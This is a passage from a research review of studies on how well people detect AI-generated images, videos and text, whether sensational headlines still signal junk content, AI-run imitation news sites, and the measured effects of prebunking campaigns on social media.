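| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50%, so none of these averages is reliably better than guessing, but people may not have been guessing. The interval for images includes both 42% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, and 65%, which would be useful. The intervals are wide partly because there are few estimates and they differ a lot. If people scored 75% on crude fakes and 35% on convincing ones, for example, the average would be 55% even though they weren't guessing in either case. The preprint, *As good as chance*, described performance as "consistently at chance level", while the published abstract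 describes it more accurately as not significantly above chance.

A separate analysis in the same paper, based on odds ratios, estimated that people detect only 39% of deepfakes. This is lower than their overall accuracy, possibly because people tend to answer "real".

A later meta-analysis of still faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), gives a more precise estimate. It pooled 51 experiments from 36 studies, with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, above chance and well within Diel and colleagues' interval for images. People did better on real faces than on fake ones. But results again varied widely between experiments, and 56% accuracy is little help to someone judging a single picture.

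*As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tried to imitate a social media feed by showing 1,276 people images, audio and video on many subjects without saying how much of it was synthetic. Average accuracy was 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound. Participants judged 65% of the real items and 61% of the synthetic ones to be real, which gives a d' of only about 0.1.

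Sound raised accuracy slightly, from 50.7% to 55.9%, for 30 videos that appeared both with and without it. Many social media platforms mute videos by default, so viewers don't get this help unless they turn the sound on. Faces were the hardest type of image, with 46.6% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for landscapes. The journal version of the study came out in 2025, but the preprint dates from 2024, so these results provide little evidence about the newest generators.

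### Why the generator matters so much

In April 2025, Högemann and colleagues asked 104 German-speaking adults to judge whether 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors were photographs or AI-generated. Half were photographs and half came from five AI models. Participants correctly identified about 68% of the AI images and 59% of the photographs. The abstract gives 63.7% as their accuracy on the AI images, but the detailed results show that this was their accuracy on all 50 pictures.

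Participants recognized 87% of the images from the model Kolors as synthetic, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. They were also overconfident about FLUX.1-dev, and the surer they were about one of its images, the more likely they were to be wrong. They did significantly better with FLUX.1-schnell, another model from the same developer, so knowing the developer is a poor guide to how convincing an image will be. Each model contributed only five images, though, and a different five could have given quite different results.

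Participants gave 576 reasons for some of their judgments of AI images. Of these, 190 concerned style, such as surfaces that looked too smooth, and 178 concerned things that made no sense in the scene. Another 82 concerned physics, mostly light and shadow, and 78 concerned geometry. For the remaining 48, people mentioned only a feeling. Several said that images from FLUX.1-dev looked too perfect or vaguely unnatural.

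"Too perfect" may be replacing badly drawn hands as a cue that an image is synthetic, but this experiment can't show whether the new cue works. The researchers analyzed only comments about AI images, so we don't know how often people also called real photographs too perfect. Professional photographs of interiors can also look very tidy.

Images from newer generators are not always harder to spot. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) describes a Microsoft quiz in which people were right 62% of the time. Their error rate was highest, at 55%, on images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator. The researchers pointed out that an image's look depends on the model's training data as well as its type. Still, images from newer GANs seem harder to spot than those from earlier generators. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes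 an experiment in which people had more trouble with faces from StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 than with faces from older systems.

Accuracy also depends on whether an image has visible flaws. In *When Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Hemon-Hildgen and Kam (2026) found that 130 participants could identify AI images with visible flaws, but did no better than chance on highly realistic ones (d' of about zero). Participants then strongly tended to assume that a person had made the image, apparently because they looked for flaws first and found none.

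### Flaws as a sign of carelessness

Someone who posts an AI image can generate several versions and choose the best. Kamali and colleagues found that this selection affected how well people could tell AI images from photographs. Their experiment collected 749,828 judgments from 50,444 participants on 450 AI images and 149 photographs, including portraits, full figures and groups. According to Högemann and colleagues, participants correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs. Both figures are well above the averages in the meta-analyses.

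A distorted hand in a published picture, like a misread word in a narrated video, therefore suggests that whoever published it didn't look closely or didn't mind. The garbled banners on the war channels that DFRLab described are an example. But as with typos, the absence of flaws is little evidence that someone made the picture with care.

Most quizzes leave out the pictures for which this cue would work best. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran each prompt several times in Midjourney v7 and kept the most realistic results. The 165 people who took his quiz were right 54% of the time. He argues that people who share AI pictures also choose their best ones. That is plausible for someone trying to deceive, but less so for a channel that publishes dozens of videos a week. Viewers may therefore notice flaws in mass-produced content more often than quiz scores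 suggest, but none of these experiments used pictures from such channels.

### Worse than guessing on faces

Several experiments, including one by Miller and colleagues using StyleGAN2, have found that people do worse than chance at telling AI faces from real ones. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports a similar result for faces of invented people made with ChatGPT. Participants correctly identified 62% of the real photographs but only 20% of the synthetic images, for an estimated overall accuracy of 41%. These participants, too, seem to have noticed a difference but misjudged which faces were real.

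One explanation for why AI faces look real is that they tend to be closer to an average face, which makes them look familiar. *Too good to be true* found that synthetic faces were more average than real ones. But Gauthier (2026) compared poor webcam photographs with ChatGPT-4o faces in a similar style, and argues in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* that this explanation is not enough. How real an AI face seems may depend partly on the photographs shown with it, just as listeners' trust in human voices depended on the other voices they heard.

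People also seem to be worse at judging faces than scam messages. In *Framing digital inauthenticity* (Sarno, Solorio and colleagues, 2026), participants classified phishing emails, phishing texts and AI-generated faces alongside real ones, and their judgments of the faces were poorer and riskier. People can judge a portrait only by its appearance, without a request to consider as there is in a scam message.

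### Are some people better at it?

Some people are consistently better than others at recognizing AI faces. In *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces* (2025), Chow, McGugin and Gauthier showed 250 people 75 pairs of faces for about 1.5 seconds each and asked which face was real. When 100 of them repeated the test a week later, their two scores correlated at 0.70, so the differences between people were not just luck.

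The best predictor was a general ability to distinguish similar objects. In one test of this ability, participants studied six invented objects and then picked them out from sets of three. Skill at recognizing faces added little once the researchers accounted for this ability, and experience with AI didn't help. But object recognition explained at most 23% of the differences between people, even after correction for measurement error.

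Chow and colleagues used an older generator because they expected scores on faces from newer ones to be too low to reveal differences between people. Their test therefore doesn't show that anyone is good at recognizing faces from the latest generators. "Super-recognizers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, have only a modest advantage. In *Too good to be true*, 36 of them outperformed a typical group by 15% and a more motivated group by 7%. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, untrained super-recognizers performed at about chance, while other untrained people did worse.

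Whether people judge an image correctly usually depends much more on the image than on the viewer, and even a skilled viewer can't find flaws that an image doesn't have. In Högemann and colleagues' data, differences between images accounted for about 24% of the variation in whether an answer was right, and differences between participants accounted for less than 1%. Chow and colleagues found clearer differences between people, partly because they chose images that would reveal such differences.

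### Moving pictures

A video gives viewers more chances to notice a mistake than a still image does, because every frame has to be right and the movement between frames has to make sense. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, tested both formats, along with software designed to detect fakes. In one experiment, 2,203 students rated 200 still faces. In another, 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second videos of people talking.

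| | People | Software A | Software B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still faces | 49% | 97% | 79% |
| Videos | 63% | 49% | 39% |

The two experiments used different software, so the columns don't show how any one program did on both faces and videos. The better of the two video programs labeled 86% of the real videos as fake. Neither had been trained on the collection the test videos came from, which probably made the task harder. The results show that software can fail badly on unfamiliar material, but they don't show that people are generally better at judging video.

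The comparison between faces and videos is also uneven for people. The researchers removed faces with visible flaws, but chose videos mainly for criteria such as sound, lighting and the speaker's position. The fake videos came from a collection of face swaps and similar manipulations first released several years ago. People may have done better on the videos because the fakes were less convincing.

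*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 US adults in November 2025 on silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, with a d' of 0.66 and almost no tendency to favor either answer. People could still see some difference between real clips and those from leading generators of the time, even though the researchers had screened the AI clips for realism.

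In *Synthetic Realities* by Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), accuracy depended strongly on how AI had made the video. The 87 participants recognized 79% of clips that animated a still image as synthetic, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had created from a written description. They recognized 49% of "outpainted" clips, in which AI had added surroundings to real footage. There were only six clips of each kind. Each method also used different software, so the experiment can't show whether the method or the software made the difference.

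In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, participants called about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones AI-generated, or fewer than half overall. These figures suggest a slight tendency to assume videos were real, although Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that people tended to assume they were synthetic.

The next table shows how often people in several of these experiments judged real and synthetic items to be real. If people were good at spotting fakes, the gap between the two columns would be large.

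| Experiment | Real items judged real | Synthetic items judged real | d' (calculated from these rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT faces | 62% | 80% | −0.54 |
| StyleGAN2 faces (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 67% | 69% | −0.06 |
| All media in a simulated feed (Cooke and colleagues) | 65% | 61% | 0.09 |
| Veo 3 clips (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 64% | 57% | 0.18 |
| Older face-swap videos (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |
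| Scenes without people (Högemann and colleagues) | 59% | 32% | 0.70 |

The rows differ in too many ways to rank the generators. They do show that people can do moderately well with some material and worse than guessing with other material, so no single accuracy figure describes how well people detect AI. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection "a moving target" and dates its portraits to July 2025, which makes its results easier to compare with later ones.

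### Blurry and recompressed clips

Poor picture quality can hide the flaws that viewers look for. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) compared how well people and software detected fakes in high- and low-resolution videos. It used AUC, the chance of rating a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video, so guessing would score 50%. People scored more than 8 percentage points higher on the high-resolution videos, while software scored about 2 points higher on average.

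Sharing a clip can also remove traces that viewers never see, because social media platforms compress videos, which discards fine detail. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) examined a frame from the generator Wan2.2 after ten rounds of such compression. The frame had lost much of the fine detail that some detection software relies on, and in this respect it resembled a real frame more closely.

In the same paper, 212 students and 13 AI specialists judged 22 clips. Both groups did worst on real footage that AI had extended, where students were right 40% of the time and specialists 29%. Much of such a clip may be genuine, which leaves fewer places for a flaw to appear. The percentages are rough because there were only a few clips of each type, but they show no sign that expertise helped.

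Blur doesn't show that a clip is synthetic, because real clips can also be blurry after being filmed badly or reposted many times. Someone making a synthetic clip can still benefit from making it look like old security footage, since viewers expect poor quality there and would have trouble seeing any flaws. Viewers can judge a clip better from a sharper copy, if they can find one.

### From quizzes to scrolling

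People scrolling through a feed may never ask whether an item is synthetic, whereas people taking a quiz know that some are. Viewers can also see a flaw without recognizing what it means. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people noticed flaws in manipulated videos but rarely connected them with manipulation.

Flaws don't seem to draw people's eyes automatically. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), 40 people watched real and AI-generated videos, sometimes to understand them and sometimes to judge whether they were AI-generated. Where they looked did not differ between real and AI-generated videos.

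People also have less time to judge an image when they are scrolling. Participants in Pavão's quiz took about seven seconds per picture on average. Quick answers were close to chance, and slower ones were more often right. The quiz didn't assign time limits, so the slower participants may just have been more careful people. Kamali and colleagues varied viewing time at random and found that it affected accuracy, which is better evidence that time itself matters.

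Most quizzes also contain equal numbers of real and synthetic items. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the d' and response bias imply that people labeled about 62% of AI clips and 36% of real ones as AI-generated. At those rates, nearly two in three of the clips a viewer suspected in the quiz would be AI-generated, compared with only one in six in a feed where one clip in ten was synthetic.

Xue and colleagues also asked participants how likely they would be to share each clip with family or friends. People who were more certain of their judgments than their accuracy justified were more willing to share and more inclined to call clips human-made. This doesn't show that overconfidence causes sharing. Participants answered the sharing question right after judging the clip's origin, so they were probably thinking about AI more than they would in a feed.

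Feeds offer clues that quizzes remove, such as captions, account names and other viewers' comments. Cooke and colleagues left these out on purpose to test what people could see for themselves. For convincing pictures, quiz scores probably overstate how often scrolling viewers would notice a visual flaw, though they might still learn of it from a comment.

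## Do sensational titles and emotional language still mark junk?

Producers use sensational titles to attract attention, so better generators won't necessarily make them rarer, as they might typos or robotic voices. A producer with the best model available can still ask it for a lurid title.

However, some producers of junk care more about being believed than about getting clicks. Someone trying to spread a false claim may do better with a calm article that reads like ordinary news. Writing one used to take some skill, but a chatbot can now do it as easily as it writes a sensational one. Sensational language could therefore remain a useful sign of clickbait but stop helping readers spot false articles written to persuade.

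### Why producers write sensational titles

Sensational titles spread partly because publishers could test them. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* describes 32,487 experiments that the US website Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Upworthy wrote several headlines for the same article, showed each visitor one of them at random and counted the clicks. The tests helped Upworthy and similar sites find the style now known as clickbait.

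Small increases in clicks mattered because few people clicked on any headline. According to *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024), Upworthy showed its test headlines more than 538 million times and received just over 8 million clicks, a rate of about 1.5%. *Negativity drives online news consumption* used the same experiments to study negative words. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review of the incentives behind negative content, reports that adding such words to a headline raises the share of people who click, whatever the story is about.

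The incentive to write clickbait can change, however. Facebook announced in November 2016 that it was adjusting its recommendations to curb clickbait. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* also distinguishes the clickbait style from whatever headline gets the most clicks, because some readers find the style annoying. A producer who only wants clicks will drop the style if a plainer title does better.

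For now, platforms reward attention. Li and Banks note that TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram pay for AI slop through programs that share revenue with creators. A channel that earns money from each view and can easily start again under another name has much less to lose from headlines that disappoint people than a newspaper with subscribers and a reputation to protect.

### How well the cue worked before AI

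Before chatbots were common, *The fingerprints of misinformation* (Carrasco-Farré, 2022) compared 92,112 articles from reliable newspapers and six kinds of unreliable website. Software scored each article's sentiment by adding up points for its emotional words, each rated from −5 (most negative) to +5 (most positive). A second score measured how much the article combined negative words with moral ones such as "honor" or "wicked".

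| Type of source | Average sentiment | Average moral language |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable newspapers | −0.19 | 3.12 |
| Clickbait | −3.09 | 4.38 |
| Conspiracy theories | −3.41 | 4.44 |
| Fake news | −3.51 | 4.66 |
| Hate speech | −6.01 | 4.41 |
| Rumors | 0.86 | 3.97 |
| Junk science | 2.52 | 3.87 |

Fake news was only about 3.3 points more negative than reliable news, a difference that one strongly negative word could produce in an article of several hundred words. Articles of the same type also varied a lot. The paper's confidence intervals imply that fake and reliable news differed by about 0.26 standard deviations in sentiment and 0.6 in moral language. So moral condemnation was a better sign of fake news than negativity, though neither is much help in judging a single article.

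Junk science, which includes pseudoscience and other dubious scientific claims, used more positive language than reliable news. It was also the closest of the six types to reliable news when Carrasco-Farré combined sentiment and moral language with two measures of complexity. A reader who watches for fear and anger would miss an upbeat article about a miracle cure.

The study probably overstates how well tone separates good sources from bad. The people who originally classified the websites looked for signs such as frequent capital letters and exaggerated wording, so style partly determined which sites counted as unreliable. The reliable articles came only from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Guardian*, which may be more restrained than most reputable outlets.

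Research on health claims supports the general pattern. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, an American Psychological Association consensus statement, cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional arguments in misinformation than in factual content. But *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content* found that COVID-19 misinformation used many fear-related words without the obvious emotional punctuation that might put readers on guard.

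### Reputable outlets write clickbait too

Reputable outlets also used sensational titles, which weakened the cue. *Differences between Health Related News Articles from Reliable and Unreliable Media* (Dhoju, Rony and Hassan, 2018) examined 27,589 health articles that 49 outlets had shared on Facebook. The reliable outlets included government agencies, medical websites and the health pages of large broadcasters. Most of the unreliable outlets had published health hoaxes that the fact-checking website Snopes debunked, so their classification depended less on style than Carrasco-Farré's did.

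The researchers counted a headline as clickbait only if two programs both classified it that way. By this standard, 40% of headlines from unreliable outlets were clickbait, compared with 27% from reliable ones. A reader who rejected every clickbait headline and accepted all the others would have a d' of only 0.35. If the two kinds of outlet published the same number of headlines, 59% of clickbait headlines would come from unreliable outlets, as would 45% of the other headlines.

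In the actual collection, most of the clickbait headlines (5,031 of 8,695) came from reliable outlets, because these had published about twice as many articles as unreliable ones. The rates depend on the definition of clickbait, and the two programs agreed only moderately. The articles themselves also differed, with an average of three quotations in those from reliable outlets and one in those from unreliable outlets.

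Social media has encouraged established outlets to use clickbait. *Click it or Leave it* (2026) describes how Upworthy's headline style spread across mainstream outlets. *How-to Present News on Social Media* (2020) found that established outlets that also publish online used less clickbait in their headlines than online-only outlets did. But when an article had a plain headline, both groups promoted it with a clickbait tweet about a quarter of the time. An article that looks respectable on a newspaper's website can therefore look like junk in a feed.

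### Readers trust clickbait less and still click

Wasike (2026), in *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, reviews earlier research on two common headline techniques. One is the forward reference, which hints at something without naming it. For example, one headline said that "he" loves the Beatles and menthol cigarettes, and readers had to click to learn that "he" was Kim Jong-Un. Forward references attract more clicks but make the story seem less credible. The other technique is to ask a question, which also attracts more clicks, though readers find question headlines less trustworthy.

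Producers who depend on advertising can profit from titles that readers distrust, because a click earns money whether or not the visitor believes the article.

Readers also distrust clickbait when AI writes the article. In June 2023, *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (Song, Suau and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,601 people in Spain and the UK to rate short articles about three false claims, including that electric cars emit harmful radiation. People wrote half of the articles and ChatGPT wrote the other half. A clickbait title lowered trust by 0.46 points on a scale of seven or eight points (the paper gives both), and the effect did not reliably depend on whether a person or ChatGPT wrote the article.

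Insults and attacks on particular groups also lowered trust in the human-written articles by 0.30 points, but seemed to make almost no difference in the ChatGPT articles. Quoting experts or data raised trust by 0.26 points. Someone who wants readers to believe an article therefore has reason to use a plain title and cite an expert, and a chatbot can easily do both.

The experiment could not show whether distrusting clickbait made people more accurate, because it included no ordinary news for comparison. Some of the articles rejected the false claim, so readers who distrusted one of them because of its title were distrusting a correction. The experiment also did not measure whether people would click.

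In a study of 858 US social media users, Wasike tested whether training helps people recognize clickbait. The training made people less willing to click on, read and share clickbait. It also improved their detection of clickbait headlines, but not their overall performance across clickbait and ordinary headlines. One likely explanation is that people learned to call more headlines clickbait, including some that weren't (response bias).

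*Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* found that people who relied on emotion were more likely to rate fake news as accurate. An alarming article may put off readers who treat alarming language as a warning sign but convince readers who become alarmed themselves.

### Is AI-made junk more or less sensational?

The largest comparison comes from the social media platform X, where users can attach explanatory notes to misleading posts. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) analyzed 82,076 posts with such notes from January 2023 to January 2025. They counted 6,024 posts as AI-made because a note said the post contained AI-generated content. They then used an AI model to classify each post's tone and topic and rate how believable it was.

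| Share of misleading posts | AI-made | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tone | 61% | 72% |
| Positive tone | 12% | 10% |
| About entertainment | 19% | 10% |
| About health | 4% | 11% |
| Low believability | 77% | 62% |

AI-made posts were less often negative, so a reader who distrusted only negative posts would catch fewer of them, though most were still negative. The study included only misleading posts, so it can't show how much more negative they were than accurate ones.

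A positive post can still be sensational. A fake picture of a celebrity might attract attention through surprise instead of anger. After the researchers adjusted for tone, topic, type of media and account size, AI-made posts received 16% more reposts and 19% more likes than other misleading posts. Posts with images or videos also received more reposts than those without. Some producers may therefore be replacing angry words with striking pictures, although the data can't show why people shared the posts.

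The method probably missed the calmest and most convincing AI content. A post counted as AI-made only if someone noticed the AI and mentioned it in a note, so plausible AI text would often have been counted among the other posts. This may help explain why only 13% of the AI-made posts had no image, video or other media, compared with 30% of the others. The low believability of the AI-made posts may also reflect which ones people noticed.

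Studies that generate their own text avoid this problem, but their results depend on the instructions researchers give the model. *MegaFake* (2024) compared machine-generated fake news with human-written examples from an existing collection. The machine-generated articles had longer sentences and a more formal style, while the human-written ones used far more emotional words. By contrast, *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) cites a study of COVID-19 misinformation in which the AI-made items were more emotional and used more eye-catching language.

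The two results need not conflict, since chatbots can write in either style. But they do mean that we can't infer the tone of junk in circulation from text made in a laboratory. A third study, *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), had three AI models imitate particular news outlets. Their articles were slightly more positive than the human originals, by 0.07 to 0.18 standard deviations. They also contained fewer names and numbers, a larger difference of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. This suggests that missing detail may be a better cue than tone, at least when nobody has asked the model for detail.

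Evidence about mass-produced videos is thinner. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, and accounts that specialize in automated AI content had posted over 80% of these. The researchers describe a strategy of publishing huge numbers of videos in the hope that a few will go viral. A producer using this strategy can try many titles with little effort and keep whichever style works, much as Upworthy did with headlines.

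On YouTube, some AI-made videos use sensational titles or emotional appeals, and others don't. The AI-narrated war channels that DFRLab investigated used lurid titles, and the Pakistani flood channel appealed to pity both before and after it adopted AI. But the "Boring History" videos that 404 Media described were advertised as dull and drew millions of views. Some people may want something calm to listen to, and producers can earn money from them too. None of these investigations measured whether AI-made videos have more sensational titles than similar videos made by people.

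### News sites that look ordinary

AI-run news sites often have a commercial motive and a respectable appearance. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, initially found 49 of them. iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* described their output as "auto-generated clickbait". *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, reported that the count had reached 3,006 by March 2026. The Decoder reported that the number had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

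NewsGuard, which sells data about such sites, counts a site only if there is strong evidence that it publishes AI content without much human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in its articles. It may therefore miss sites whose operators remove these messages. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a much higher count of more than 15,000 for French sites alone. Both counts show that such sites are common, but neither measures how sensational their headlines are.

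Many of the sites on NewsGuard's list have bland names such as Times Business News, and all of them could pass for ordinary news sites. Advertisers often fund them unknowingly because automated systems place the ads. These sites can have a sober name and layout and still use exaggerated headlines to attract clicks.

Some companies buy a respectable name instead of inventing one. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and turned them into AI content mills, then stopped publishing after an investigation by the technology magazine Futurism. Readers who had learned to trust one of those sites had no reason to expect junk from it.

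Political campaigning gives a clearer example of a producer who wants to be believed. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) examines sites of unknown origin that targeted important US House races. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, said it covered Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about the same Democratic candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). ChatGPT cited sites in this network in about half of its answers to test questions about competitive races.

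Whether or not AI wrote these stories, the sites are persuasive because they look like modest local newspapers. Readers would learn little by checking for lurid headlines, but if they looked through the list of stories, they would soon notice that all of them were about the same person.

Careless AI text can also appear in real newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) checked 100 articles that detection software had labeled AI-generated and 100 that it had labeled human-written, and found at least one made-up claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Typical errors included invented quotations and wrong statistics. These errors are hard to notice from the tone, because an invented quotation can sound as sober as a real one.

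### What the cue catches and what it misses

Dhoju and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what would happen if some producers switched to calmer titles. Suppose half of the unreliable outlets want readers to believe them and use AI to cut their share of clickbait headlines from 40% to 27%, the same as reliable outlets, while the other half change nothing. About 34% of headlines from unreliable outlets would then be clickbait, and d' would fall from 0.35 to 0.18. If half of all headlines came from unreliable outlets, someone who judged headlines by this cue would be right 53% of the time, down from 56%.

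The two groups differ greatly, which the average doesn't show. Sensational titles work as well as before for spotting junk from outlets that still seek clicks, but they don't help with outlets that have switched. If a growing share of junk comes from producers who want to be believed, sensational titles will become a less useful cue, even if they remain just as common on the channels where people first learned to avoid them.

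A sensational title is still a reason to be wary of ad-funded channels and sites that compete for each click, although many reputable outlets use such titles too. It helps little in spotting imitation local news, upbeat pseudoscience or careless AI articles in ordinary newspapers. Several studies with different methods agree that sensational titles were a modestly valid sign of junk before AI, so the evidence for that is fairly good. There is much weaker evidence that AI-made junk is calmer, because the X data over-represent AI content that people noticed and the laboratory results conflict.

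Researchers could settle the question by collecting titles from AI-made and human-made channels on the same subjects and separately checking the content's accuracy. They would also need careful channels for comparison.

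## Does prebunking help against polished AI content?

Sensational language can persist even as AI generators improve, because producers choose to use it, so people could still benefit from learning to recognize it. One way to teach them is prebunking, which researchers also call inoculation. Prebunking warns people about misleading content before they see it, usually with a weakened example.

### How inoculation works

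The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened germ so that it can fight the real one later. Similarly, people who have seen a weak version of a misleading argument, and learned what is wrong with it, should resist a strong one more easily.

Early inoculations each protected one belief. Many newer ones teach people to recognize techniques that appear in many misleading claims, so the teacher doesn't need to know what the next claim will be.

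In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five prebunking videos, each about 90 seconds long. The videos covered emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains what is wrong with the technique, and shows it in harmless, often funny examples, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. Viewers then judge new posts on other topics to test whether they can apply the lesson.

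Inoculation may still work against polished content because it teaches people to notice attention-getting devices and bad arguments instead of typos or robotic voices. A false dichotomy, for example, presents two options as if they were the only ones. One test headline claimed that we must either improve the education system or deal with crime. A chatbot could make that sentence more elegant without removing the false choice.

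Producers can still avoid the techniques people have learned to recognize. The imitation local newspapers, for example, looked modest and ordinary. Inoculation also may not remove the credibility that content gains from being familiar or easy to read, since Ye and colleagues found that general warnings did not reliably reduce the truth effect.

Roozenbeek and colleagues first tested the videos in six online experiments with 6,464 Americans. Participants watched either an inoculation video or one about freezer burn, then rated 10 posts. On average, half of the posts used the technique from the inoculation video, and half were similar but didn't use it. The inoculation videos improved people's ability to recognize the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They had smaller effects on how well people distinguished the two kinds of post when rating trustworthiness (0.10 to 0.44) or saying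 what they would share (0.10 to 0.34).

The manipulative posts weren't necessarily false. These experiments therefore show that people can learn to recognize a technique and place less trust in posts that use it, but not that they become better at telling true claims from false ones.

### A quiz on YouTube

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies as YouTube ads. About 967,000 people in the US watched one of them for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers a headline and asked which technique it contained, if any. A control group with similar demographics answered the same questions without seeing the videos. In total, 22,632 people answered.

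The videos increased correct answers by about 5% on average. In a later paper, some of the same researchers described the gain as 5% to 10%, but the original paper gives only the lower figure. The original researchers had set 0.10 in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, measured by Cohen's h, which compares two percentages. The effect was 0.09, equivalent to an increase from 50% to about 54.5%.

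The gain was larger for false dichotomies (0.13) than for emotional language (0.05). This is mildly encouraging for the use of prebunking against polished content, because a false choice can mislead people even in calm prose. But the researchers used only three headlines for each technique, and results varied between them. For example, viewers did no better than the control group on a headline about an airline's "SO heartwarming" treatment of its passengers.

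Every headline in the quiz contained a technique, so "none of these" was never the right answer. People who had simply become more suspicious would also have scored higher. The treated viewers had also chosen not to skip the advertisement, which may mean they were more interested in the subject than the control group.

The videos cost about five cents per view. If the 5% gain is real, each additional person who could name the technique up to a day later cost roughly a dollar. The researchers made the videos with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which owns YouTube. One of the paper's authors worked at Jigsaw.

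### A larger effect on Instagram

Instagram users may give an advertisement only a few seconds, so van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) used a 19-second video in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. The video warned viewers about emotional manipulation, using an invented headline that linked yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". In February 2025, the campaign reached 375,597 people aged 18 to 34 in the UK.

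One to ten days later, the researchers asked people in a poll whether a fictitious headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma (also called a false dichotomy). They repeated the poll after five months, probably with different people.

| Correct answers | Watched the video | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Within ten days | 59.6% of 403 | 38.2% of 403 |
| Five months later | 66.4% of 244 | 44.0% of 432 |

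The gap of 21 to 22 percentage points is more than four times the gain on YouTube. However, the poll was a very limited test, because Instagram allowed only one question with two answers. The control group did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so something about the headline or the answers must have led people towards "false dilemma". Viewers had just learned about scare tactics, so some may have chosen "fearmongering" because it sounded familiar.

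The two groups also differed in more than the video. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow true random assignment, so the researchers used birth months, taking the control group from people born in April, July or October. This was reasonable, since birth month should have little to do with spotting manipulation. But they polled only the treated users who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those it reached, and didn't select the control group in a similar way, for example by showing it an unrelated video and polling only those who watched half. People who keep watching an advertisement about manipulation may already be better at recognizing it.

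Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the gap lasted because people remember a short lesson about one technique more easily than a complicated one. But the gap would also have lasted if the groups had differed from the start. Earlier research on the emotional-language video from the YouTube trial found that its effect faded within 48 hours.

Of the people invited to the poll, only 0.85% of the treated group and 0.34% of the control group answered it. Treated users were also about three times as likely to click on a link to learn more (0.31% vs. 0.11%), but they had already shown interest by watching the video.

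Even if the video caused the whole difference, most people reached by a real campaign wouldn't benefit. If 12% of them gained 21 percentage points and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be about 2.6 points. Google Jigsaw funded the study, and three of its authors worked for Reality Team, which helped run the campaign.

### No visible change in sharing on Twitter

Someone can answer a poll correctly and still share misleading posts. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, studied what people posted on Twitter (now X). Their two campaigns, in September 2021 and September 2022, drew on 967,640 accounts that followed users whose posts others had flagged as misleading. One group was meant to see a 30-second video about emotional manipulation, and the other a video about how children learn.

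The researchers used software to measure the emotions in people's posts and NewsGuard ratings to measure the reliability of the news sites they linked to. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. In the first campaign, for example, about 0.47% of posts with links in each group linked to unreliable sites.

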